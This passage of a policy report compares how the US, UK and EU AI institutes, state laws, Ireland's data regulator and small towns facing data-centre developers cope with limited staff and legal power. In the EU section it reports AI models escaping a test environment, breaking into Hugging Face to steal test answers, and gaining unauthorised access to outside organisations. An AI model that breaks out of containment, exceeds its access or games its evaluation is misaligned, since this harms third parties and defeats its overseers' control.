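The centre lost two directors in four months. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead it. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gave a milder account from people familiar with the matter, who said the department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the paperwork.

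At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The invitation became public only in October, through Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. The White House therefore seems to have become involved in managing the centre in the spring, well before the informal reporting that came to light in November.

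In May, after announcing the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website that described them. It gave no explanation.

The June executive order gave other agencies a job that some officials thought CAISI was already doing. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report. The instruction came amid concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing and share its results within the government.

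In the same month, the government imposed export controls on Mythos and another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls the result a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. CAISSI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer found little sign that the tests influenced the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

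Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head, and he still held both jobs in November.

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two weeks later, three of its senior officials were reported to be moving to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. In November, former officials described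 the arrangement with the White House as informal reporting.

### Was it lack of capacity or political control?

A larger staff would have changed few of these events. If CAISSI had had as many researchers and lawyers as OpenAI but the same political leaders, the White House could still have removed Burns, and Fall could still have left. The centre tested Fable before the government restricted it, so a shortage of testers does not explain why its findings had little influence.

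The end of public reports also looks like a political decision. The centre published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, more than a month after the reported instruction to stop, so it still had the people to write a substantial report. That assessment, which is about a Chinese competitor, is the only known exception to the halt. In late November it was still the newest item on the centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

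That exception could mean that officials wanted to publicise the limits of Chinese models and keep quiet about those of American ones. Budd, a Republican, praised the centre for publicising the limits of Chinese models when he asked the White House to let it publish again. A less cynical explanation is that a detailed account of what an American model can do to a power grid might help attackers, and that tests of unreleased models involve commercial secrets, whereas anyone can examine an open-weight model. A blanket halt is still a crude way to protect such details, since the centre could publish summaries without them. Under either explanation, the centre stopped publishing because it was told to, and hiring more evaluators would not have changed that.

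Lack of capacity better explains why CAISI never did some work and could not do other work alone. IFP says there are too few experts to brief policymakers often or to answer questions about weaknesses in AI systems already running in sensitive government networks.

The centre also relies on companies to help build its tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds testing tools for government and industry, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale had the expertise and capacity to build good tests. Scale ran about 30 models on the questions. The models were right about half the time on average, and they usually answered even when they had identified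 a question as possibly dangerous.

This division of labour was sensible, and the resulting benchmark is useful, but it was the partnership's first and came more than a year and a half after the partnership began. Scale says it could easily build more in any field the government cares about. A centre with a few dozen staff may find it hard to refuse such offers, or to judge whether the tests it gets are the ones it needs.

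Political control can reduce capacity. Good researchers have less reason to join an office that has lost two directors, cannot publish its work and might move to another building. The centre's small size also makes it easier to control. If it has about 30 people, moving three senior officials removes a tenth of its staff and probably a larger share of its leadership. A statute would give it some protection, and Transformer suggests that the added stability might help it recruit.

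Some people welcome the White House's interest because it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The June decisions give this argument some support. CAISI had relevant test results, but presidential advisers made the decisions, and they might listen to a centre that reports to one of them. So far there is little evidence that closeness to the White House has brought money. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the centre for fiscal year 2027, but IFP says it prepared that request before the release of Mythos Preview, so the request reflects earlier plans.

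Britain's institute is also close to political leaders. Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was its chief technology officer, and in September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The Treasury announced the extra £120 million a month later. This shows that an institute can have close political ties and still grow, though the timing doesn't prove that the appointment brought the money.

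Critics of the American arrangement worry that officials could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders cannot check because the centre publishes nothing about American models. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

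### What Britain's larger budget has bought

UK AISI has used its funding mainly to hire people. It says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and attributes this partly to an unusual structure that lets it operate like a start-up inside the government. It also has substantial computing resources and what it calls "priority access to top models".

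UK AISI's staff find flaws that others miss. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, and none from CAISSI. This is the best public evidence that UK AISI, the larger institute, gets better results from similar voluntary arrangements, but it is indirect. CAISSI may have reported flaws privately or in classified form, and the developers wrote the cards and decided whom to credit. Listing a flaw in a system card also doesn't prove that the developer has fixed it.

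UK AISI has also kept publishing. It released a *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the journal *Science* published its large experiments on how AI models persuade people. In another study, UK AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. It found that GLM-5.2 and another recent Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

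CAISSI looked at the same question for GLM-5.2 and reached a compatible answer, judging the model's hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. An institute with an eighth of the budget did well enough on a single, well-defined test of a model that anyone can download. The larger budget probably matters more for work that takes many people a long time, such as following a trend across dozens of models or trying hundreds of ways around a developer's safeguards.

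UK AISI's funding does not give it the right to see a model, and its priority access rests on agreements with the companies. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, stressed its role in scientific research and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), which republishes parliamentary answers. Under that approach, a medical regulator might restrict a hospital's use of a chatbot, but UK AISI would still need the developer's permission to test the model behind it.

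A well-funded institute has some bargaining power. Developers benefit from free expert testing, and a company that withdrew would have to explain why. This gives them a reason to cooperate when the testing is good, which may be one of the less obvious benefits of Britain's spending. The institute has less bargaining power when a developer expects an embarrassing result or is racing a competitor to release a model.

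Britain depends on the developers for more than access. The same Treasury package includes £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That is twice the government's contribution and about three times UK AISI's yearly budget, though credits cost a developer less than their face value. UK AISI gets none of this money, but if the government wanted to make testing compulsory, it would have to impose it on two of the companies supplying its new laboratory.

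## Does legal power make up for a small staff?

Unlike UK AISI, the EU AI Office can compel developers to cooperate. But it has fewer than half as many people as UK AISI working on the most advanced models. If legal power can substitute for staff, the Office's first months of enforcement should offer some evidence.

### What the AI Office may do

The Office's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that they are meant to escalate. The Office can start by demanding documents, such as safety reports and summaries of training data. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer then has to give the evaluators access, which can include access to source code. If the Office finds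 a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to fix it and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the European Commission can make legally binding.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, and more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Commission can also fine a developer for ignoring a request for information or refusing access.

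Such large fines are the best argument that legal power can make up for a small staff. In Becker's terms, even a 1% chance of a €9 billion fine costs a company €90 million on average, which is more than most shortcuts in safety testing would save. But €9 billion is the upper limit, and the Commission has to build a case that survives an appeal.

Using the powers also takes work. A regulation in force since 10 August covers the selection of experts, the company's access to the case file, its written reply to preliminary findings, and time limits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Each of these steps needs lawyers. The Office also has more products to supervise, because a recent amendment to the AI Act put it in charge of AI systems that run on their maker's own model and those built into very large online platforms.

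### Who does the work

The Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team, with 34 people, and the AI safety team, with 38, do most of the enforcement.

Other published figures for the safety team differ slightly. *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, in The Next Web, reported 36 staff in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had "over 40". All three figures almost certainly describe the same team, and departures or different ways of counting temporary staff could explain the differences.

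The Commission wants to add 38 posts, which is coincidentally also the size of the existing safety team. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the EU was already expanding the Office by 38 people, but Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed the posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The European Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), supports Soares, since it lists about 40 contract jobs during 2027 that the Commission may postpone or cancel. If the Commission fills all 38 posts, the two enforcement teams will grow by about half, to roughly 110 people, but too late for the cases that began in 2026.

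The conditions in the recruitment notice also help explain why hiring is slow. Applicants must be EU citizens, speak two EU languages and pass a standard EU recruitment test, and the first contract lasts only one year. Salaries in earlier advertisements ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000 and were lightly taxed, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Appointments took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce an appointment until July 2026.

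Nationality limits hiring in two ways. The citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI researchers, whereas UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. There is also informal pressure, though no quota, to balance staff among the member states. A European Commission (2026) vacancy notice encourages applicants from under-represented countries but reserves no posts for them.

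The Office gets some expertise from outside. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts, who can come from outside the EU. The Commission has also hired the evaluator METR to help its regulators spot signs that a model might escape human control, according to The Irish Times (2026). But the Office's own staff still have to turn an expert's warning into a legal case.

### The first months of enforcement

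Before August, the Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. One member of the European Parliament wanted the EU to obtain Mythos "at any cost", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*. When asked about the Office's capacity, Virkkunen noted, among other things, that access would become mandatory in August where necessary. More evaluators would probably have made little difference before then, because the Office could not compel Anthropic to do anything. The Office has since gained that power, while its staff has stayed much the same.

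In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the answers to their test. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, said "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Outsiders cannot watch a developer's internal tests, so a larger staff would have learned of it sooner only if OpenAI had told them.

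It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers the incident, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. But one of the models involved was Sol, OpenAI's flagship, which may no longer have counted as unreleased, since developers were already ranking GPT-5.6 Sol on a coding leaderboard by the end of July. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. A few good lawyers could use these points to argue that the incident is covered, but only a court can settle the question.

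The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Many of the questions concerned copyright. Selected developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

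A small office can send 30 questionnaires almost as easily as three, but reading the answers takes far more time. The Office's two enforcement teams have 72 people, including lawyers and administrators, which is just over two for each company. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. If the safety team divided its 38 people equally among five developers, each developer would get seven or eight. That is enough to question a company's claims, but probably not to run many long evaluations at once.

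In October, the Office was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions into other organisations, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In Anthropic's case, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission later confirmed that it had asked both companies about every case in which a model escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. Members of the scientific panel contributed questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

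Legal power clearly helped here, because the AI Office could make an inadequate answer punishable, whereas UK AISI could only have asked again. More staff would matter at the next stage, when someone has to check the replies against logs and test results. So far, the Office's requests have not led to any publicly known fine or order.

A fine or a recall would also depend on politics. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest online platforms. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, say that the Commission's president personally delayed a fine over Google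 Search earlier in the year, after competition officials had prepared it. If so, more staff would not have produced a quicker decision. Zenner and Koomen also put the staffing shortfall for supervising the Digital Markets Act at 76%, so the Commission evidently can fine a large company while short of people, but this does not show that it can supervise one continuously.

### National authorities

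National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, as opposed to the models behind them. For example, if a small company builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model, a national authority usually supervises the chatbot. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT, however, because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model.

Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one authority to check products already on sale and another to approve the organisations that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026, the Commission's list had a single point of contact for only eight of the 27 states.

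The nineteen missing states may have been late for reasons other than a shortage of staff. Some governments may have chosen an authority but not notified the Commission, and others may have been waiting for their parliaments to pass a law. In either case, the immediate problem was political or administrative delay, which more inspectors could not have fixed. The EU has since postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, which gives the late states more time. But since August, national authorities have shared responsibility for the bans on harmful AI practices and the new labelling rules, and a state without a working authority cannot enforce either.

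### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents (within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York), and send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services receives developers' filings, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law sets a minimum staff, so the size of each team depends largely on the state's budget and its lawyers' other work.

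More staff could achieve only a limited amount with these powers. Even if California caught every violation, a developer that gained $10 million by skipping a required safety test would still profit after paying a single $1 million penalty. An expert evaluator employed by either state would also have little to evaluate. The states receive summaries rather than the underlying test results, and neither law provides an independent way to verify the summaries, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out.

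California also faces the circular problem that regulators have with models used only internally. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies that have yearly revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The state may be unable to demand the computing figure until it knows that the law applies, and SB 53 does not require developers to register.

A proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Energy Department demand a model's code, training data and internal parameters, but the department would first have to know whom to ask. New York's disclosure statements reduce this problem, though the state's register identifies the company and not the systems it runs internally. EU law is stronger because it covers particular models. Developers must alert the Commission once they realise that a model they are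 building will rank among the most advanced.

The lack of a register matters less for well-known developers such as OpenAI, which California would already suspect is covered. It matters more for a newcomer, or for a company that keeps its best model for its own use. Skilled analysts could sometimes estimate the computing power used to train such a model from chip purchases and electricity use. Staff can therefore partly make up for a missing legal power, though a compulsory form would be cheaper and more reliable.

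### When developers sue

Developers can also challenge the law itself. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative models. xAI argued that the law unconstitutionally took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. In April xAI sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado replaced the law in May, but the state had postponed it once and was looking for a compromise before xAI sued.

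Defending such a case is affordable for a large state. Three state lawyers working on nothing else for two years would cost $1.5 million, at $250,000 a year each including overheads. A state that loses a constitutional case may also have to pay the winner's lawyers. In 2012 California reimbursed the video-game industry $950,000 in legal fees after the Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on selling violent games to children. The Court reduced this risk in 2025 by ruling that a company that wins only a preliminary injunction cannot recover its fees. A state that expects to lose therefore has a reason to repeal its law before the final judgment.

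California has a large legal department and long experience of constitutional cases, which makes it a "repeat player" in Galanter's terms, so these sums are unlikely to decide whether it defends a law. A small state with only one or two lawyers who understand AI is more vulnerable, because a single case could occupy them for years and leave nobody to enforce the law.

### What happened in Ireland

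Ireland's Data Protection Commission is a longer-running test of whether legal power makes up for limited capacity. Most large American platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator leads most investigations of them under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. It can impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, a higher limit than the AI Office has for general-purpose models.

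Critics say the Irish regulator has barely used this power. Zenner and Koomen cite the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who found that it dismissed 99.93% of complaints without a substantive decision and had never completed an inquiry into Google. They call the regulator under-resourced, but also criticise Ireland for appointing a former Meta lobbyist as a commissioner.

The Irish regulator has answered earlier criticism by pointing to its fines. In its 2022 annual report, it said it had issued two-thirds of the fines in Europe that year, evidently by value. It fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 and TikTok €530 million in 2025. It also says it resolves many complaints by agreement. If a company hands over a person's data after a call from the regulator, the person may be satisfied without a formal decision, so the 99.93% figure could make the regulator look less effective than it is. This defence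 does not explain the unfinished Google inquiries.

A lack of money doesn't fully explain them either. The regulator's yearly budget grew from under €2 million in 2014 to about €28 million in 2024. The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, also expanded the regulator's powers, so it is unclear whether the money or the new powers led to the large fines that followed. Long appeals are also an obstacle, even for a richer enforcer. Google's appeals ended more than seven years after the European Commission fined it €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

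Two Irish cases more clearly separate a regulator's capacity from its willingness to impose large fines. In December 2020 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other European regulators objected, and in 2021 their joint board required a reassessment that raised the fine to €225 million. In the 2023 Meta case, the Irish regulator did not want to impose a fine until the board overruled it. The Irish regulator had enough staff to complete both investigations, and the much larger penalties came from other regulators who took a stricter view of the same facts. The AI Act also has a board of national representatives, but it is advisory and cannot overrule the AI Office.

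## How do local governments fare against data-centre developers and AI vendors?

Most local governments have far less money than Ireland's regulator, and a large project can reach them with little warning. They decide on permits and buy AI tools, and some also regulate how businesses use AI. One of the best-documented data-centre disputes took place in Saline Township, a farming community of 2,277 people near Ann Arbor, Michigan.

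### Saline Township

In the summer of 2025 Related Digital, a data-centre developer, applied to rezone 575 acres of the township's farmland. It did not at first publicly name its client, Oracle, which is building the campus as part of its partnership with OpenAI. The township had not been looking for a data centre. "It just suddenly came to the township," its attorney, Fred Lucas, told The Sun Times News.

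The planning commission rejected the application, and on 10 September the township board did the same. Two days later the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued. On 1 October the board voted to settle. On 15 October, five weeks after the board's refusal, a county court entered a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order. Nobody has won at trial, but the court can fine either side for breaking the terms, as Lucas explained to residents (Planet Detroit, 2025).

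The board voted 4–1 to refuse the rezoning and later 4–1 to settle, so at least three of its five members voted for both. The supervisor, Jim Marion, cast the only vote against settling, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. The township's minutes wrongly suggested that the board had voted behind closed doors, and a resident, Kathryn Haushalter, challenged the settlement partly on that ground. Planet Detroit reported in February 2026 that a judge had found a video showed an open vote.

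The board bargained before it settled, and it raised the payments by more than half:

| Payment | Related Digital's offer | Final settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland preservation | $2 million | $4 million |
| Fire services | $5 million | $8 million |
| Community projects | $2 million | $2 million |
| Total | $9 million | $14 million |

Related Digital also agreed not to enlarge the site or use water-intensive evaporative cooling, to keep noise below 55 decibels, to repair neighbours' wells if its water use dried them up, and to restore the land if the data centre closed. It expects to pay the township at least $1.6 million a year in taxes until 2039.

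Whether $14 million was a good price depends on what the project is worth, and published figures range from $7 billion to $43 billion. Planet Detroit gave the cost as $7 billion, and Michigan Public (2025), citing the Financial Times, gave $10 billion. Related Digital (2026) gave $16 billion when it announced the financing in April, which is the best figure for the campus itself. Oracle then used a valuation of $43 billion when it applied for a tax break. That probably includes the computers, because the tax break covered equipment as well as land and buildings. One resident, Tim Bruneau, thought the $14 million was "probably a joke for them". It is less than a tenth of 1% of the $16 billion figure.

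The township did better over the tax break. It had no more money than in September, but it could now rely on a court document. The settlement required it to grant a tax break, and Oracle asked for a 50% reduction over 12 years on the full $43 billion. The board instead used the $4.8 billion valuation mentioned in the settlement, about a ninth as much, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). It also added a clause letting local governments reclaim the money if the project breaks certain conditions.

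### Did money or law decide the case?

Saline Township's own lawyers thought the case would be hard to win. Michigan forbids exclusionary zoning, in which a community unreasonably keeps out a legitimate use of land. The township had an industrial category in its zoning rules but had never applied it to any land. Related Digital's lawyers called the category "mere window dressing", according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. They also cited a Michigan judge's 1970s opinion that a zoning category applied to no land is invalid.

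David Landry, a municipal law specialist who represented the township on behalf of its insurer, said that a claim of exclusionary zoning is difficult to disprove "unless there's a severe impact on your infrastructure". The plaintiffs would have to show a need for the data centre, but according to The Sun Times News, Landry thought a court could reasonably count need across the whole county.

The township couldn't afford to lose, either. Its insurance covered zoning cases only up to $500,000, and legal fees alone could have used up much of that. The plaintiffs' attorney had warned that they might also seek damages on behalf of the landowners. Lucas told residents that a court had recently ordered a township in northern Michigan to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, although he called such an outcome rare. A judgment of that size would have cost Saline Township about $22,000 per resident.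 "The Township does not have the money to fight these big companies," said trustee Dean Marion in The Saline Post's *Embattled Saline Township Board on the Data Center*.

A township with Related Digital's money and the same zoning rules would probably still have ended up with a data centre. It could have risked a trial, as Jim Marion wanted to, and might have held out for a better price. But its defence would have been just as weak, and Lucas pointed out that even a win would not have stopped someone from building a data centre on the land later. A cheaper defence would have had little effect on the choice between fighting and settling, since the insurer was already supplying a specialist lawyer. The township therefore settled mostly because of the law, though its lack of money explains some of the hurry and perhaps the price.

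Capacity may have mattered more in the years before the application. A township with a full-time planner might have noticed that it had no land in its industrial category and set aside a suitable site. That would have removed Related Digital's strongest argument. Lucas seems to agree that having an industrial site is the remedy, because he expects the data centre to protect the township from similar claims by giving it one. He also said other communities might have more room to resist.

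Haushalter's lawyer also argued that the township's ordinance prohibited rezoning with conditions attached and required officials to return such applications without considering them, which the board may have missed. The judge refused to let Haushalter intervene because the case was closed and she had waited several months. If she was right about the ordinance, the board could have sent the application back in July, though the landowners could still have sued over the lack of industrial land.

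Some board members blamed politics. The treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said a judge would have favoured the project because Governor Gretchen Whitmer wanted it. Nothing suggests that the court would have decided on that basis, but the complaint did describe data centres as a land use that the state and county encouraged, which helped the plaintiffs argue that the township had no good reason to exclude one.

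The lawsuit also prevented residents from voting on the project. In neighbouring Augusta Township, the board approved a rezoning, which voters could challenge in a referendum. Saline Township's board had refused a rezoning, and voters cannot overturn a court's consent judgment, as Lucas explained in *Tensions Boil at Saline Township Meeting as Data Center Moves Forward* (Sheldon, 2025).

Lucas called suing after a zoning refusal "a common tactic" (WEMU, *Saline Township to discuss response to data center lawsuit*, 2025), and larger places face such lawsuits too. In August 2026 a data-centre developer sued the city of Gibraltar, Michigan, over a one-year pause on new projects (Allnutt, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*, 2026). A lawsuit against Monroe Township in New Jersey, which banned data centres completely, seeks more than $300 million on each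 count, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. A small town has to take such demands seriously long before a court rules on them.

### Secret negotiations

The fight in Saline Township was at least public, but many local governments negotiate under nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), in which officials promise not to reveal what a company tells them. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and Viktor Newby, a student there, sent records requests to every locality in Virginia with an existing or proposed data centre. They found at least one NDA with a data-centre company in 25 of 31 localities, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

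Bonds and Newby counted 31 localities, though some news reports describe them as projects. The figure shows that NDAs are common, but it doesn't show that officials negotiated every project in secret. Amazon also builds warehouses, so some of its agreements may not concern data centres, and one it signed with the city of Fredericksburg in 2018 apparently led to no project.

At an earlier stage of the research, Uphaus reported in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that the agreements often stopped officials from revealing a project's size and its demand for energy and water. Culpeper County's agreement identified the other party only as "The Company". Amazon's version covered anything that officials "reasonably should" consider confidential. A part-time official without a lawyer or legal department to work out what that means may find it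 safest to say nothing.

A company that negotiates with many towns already has an advantage over each of them, and secrecy adds to it. Suppose a data-centre developer has made deals with nine towns and is now talking to a tenth. The developer knows the lowest price each of the nine accepted, while the tenth town knows only what it has been offered. If the nine have signed NDAs, their officials may be unable to help.

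Small governments depend heavily on that kind of help. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, interviewed local officials for *Before Breaking Ground* (2026). Nearly all of them had wondered who else had dealt with the same problem, and they mostly relied on informal calls to officials elsewhere. An NDA can also stop a town from showing the plans to a nearby university or to a resident who is an engineer, so the governments least able to pay for expertise can lose free sources of it.

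FAS also collected ten agreements between local governments and data-centre developers, several of them through public records requests. These community benefit agreements, as FAS calls them, are binding contracts in which a company promises a community money, infrastructure or limits on its operations. Unlike a zoning ordinance, which applies to every project of a certain type, each agreement applies to one project and can include promises that an ordinance could not. Even officials with years of data-centre experience told FAS that they had learned about these agreements only in the previous six months.

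The terms vary so much that a town could learn a lot from reading them:

| Place | Payments to the community | Tax relief for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | $20 million to two funds | None in the agreement |
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa | $18 million over the life of the project | 70% rebate for 20 years, worth about $529 million |
| Festus, Missouri | $40 million over ten years, plus $5 million for a fire station | 75–100% off the tax on equipment for 25 years |
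| St Louis, Missouri | $30 per square foot, or almost $16 million | None |
| Frederick County, Maryland | More than $110 million | None in the agreement |

The payments alone are a poor guide to who made the best deal. Cedar Rapids will give back about 29 times as much in tax as it receives for its community fund. But it expects the project to generate up to $1 billion in property tax, so it would still keep several hundred million dollars. The projects also differ in size, and a company will pay more for a site with good power lines. Still, a town offered $10 million for a large tax break would benefit from knowing that St Louis got $16 million and gave no tax break.

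Some of the promises are also hard to enforce. Pima County in Arizona received financial projections that the company is not obliged to meet. Lancaster can ask for noise tests only after a complaint, and at most once every two years. Water utilities told FAS that they have no standard reports from individual data centres, so they cannot compare actual water use with what a company promised when it applied. A better-staffed town might have negotiated tighter clauses, but it would still need the company's figures to enforce them.

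Data-centre developers give several reasons for secrecy. The most practical is the price of land. Neila Wilson, who manages data-centre engineering at Visa, said that once a seller knows who the buyer is, "the price goes up exponentially", according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. Companies also want to hide their plans from competitors. In Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*, Wes Cummins, chief executive of Applied Digital, said that plans for a new campus can be inside information about a listed company, and that an NDA protects officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. He also admitted that NDAs feel "sneaky to people".

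Officials who sign non-disclosure agreements say they learn more as a result. Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, argued that companies share information earlier and with more people when it is protected. Larry Padora, a county commissioner in Pennsylvania, signed an agreement after his lawyer advised that the state's open-records law would override it anyway. He said it did not change how he talked to residents, although he kept Amazon's name to himself until its role became public.

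These are reasonable arguments for a short period of secrecy while a company is buying land, but they don't justify hiding a project's water use afterwards. Google bought a 312-acre site in Botetourt County, Virginia, for $14 million in 2025. When a local newspaper asked for the contracts to supply the site with water, the water authority blacked out the amount, according to WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026). In Boyce, Louisiana, every member of the board that negotiated a $3.6 billion project with Applied Digital signed an NDA. The board approved the deal in April 2026 with little public discussion. Officials and the company later told residents that an environmental study had found a negligible impact, but would not release the study.

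Projects can also get built without secrecy. West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, signed no NDAs for a $10 billion data centre and published the agreements on power, water and land on its website. Huangpu reported in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* that Craig High, a township supervisor in Pennsylvania, refused to sign an NDA and never got the meeting he had been offered. The company, Talen Energy, went ahead with its application, and county officials have repeatedly voted against the rezoning.

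### How towns, states and companies have responded

In March 2026 Microsoft announced that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise at a hearing in Ohio a few months later. Many data-centre developers couldn't easily follow Microsoft, because their clients bind them to secrecy. Some executives now consider NDAs bad for business, since residents can turn against a project when they discover that officials signed one.

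Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, has banned NDAs for data-centre projects, but only in agencies under his control. The ban would have covered his economic development secretary, who signed an NDA with Amazon, but it does not cover the county and township officials who decide on zoning. The state House passed a broader bill by 171 votes to 31, which would limit a tax exemption to data centres whose owners promise not to use NDAs. The bill was still pending in the Senate in late summer.

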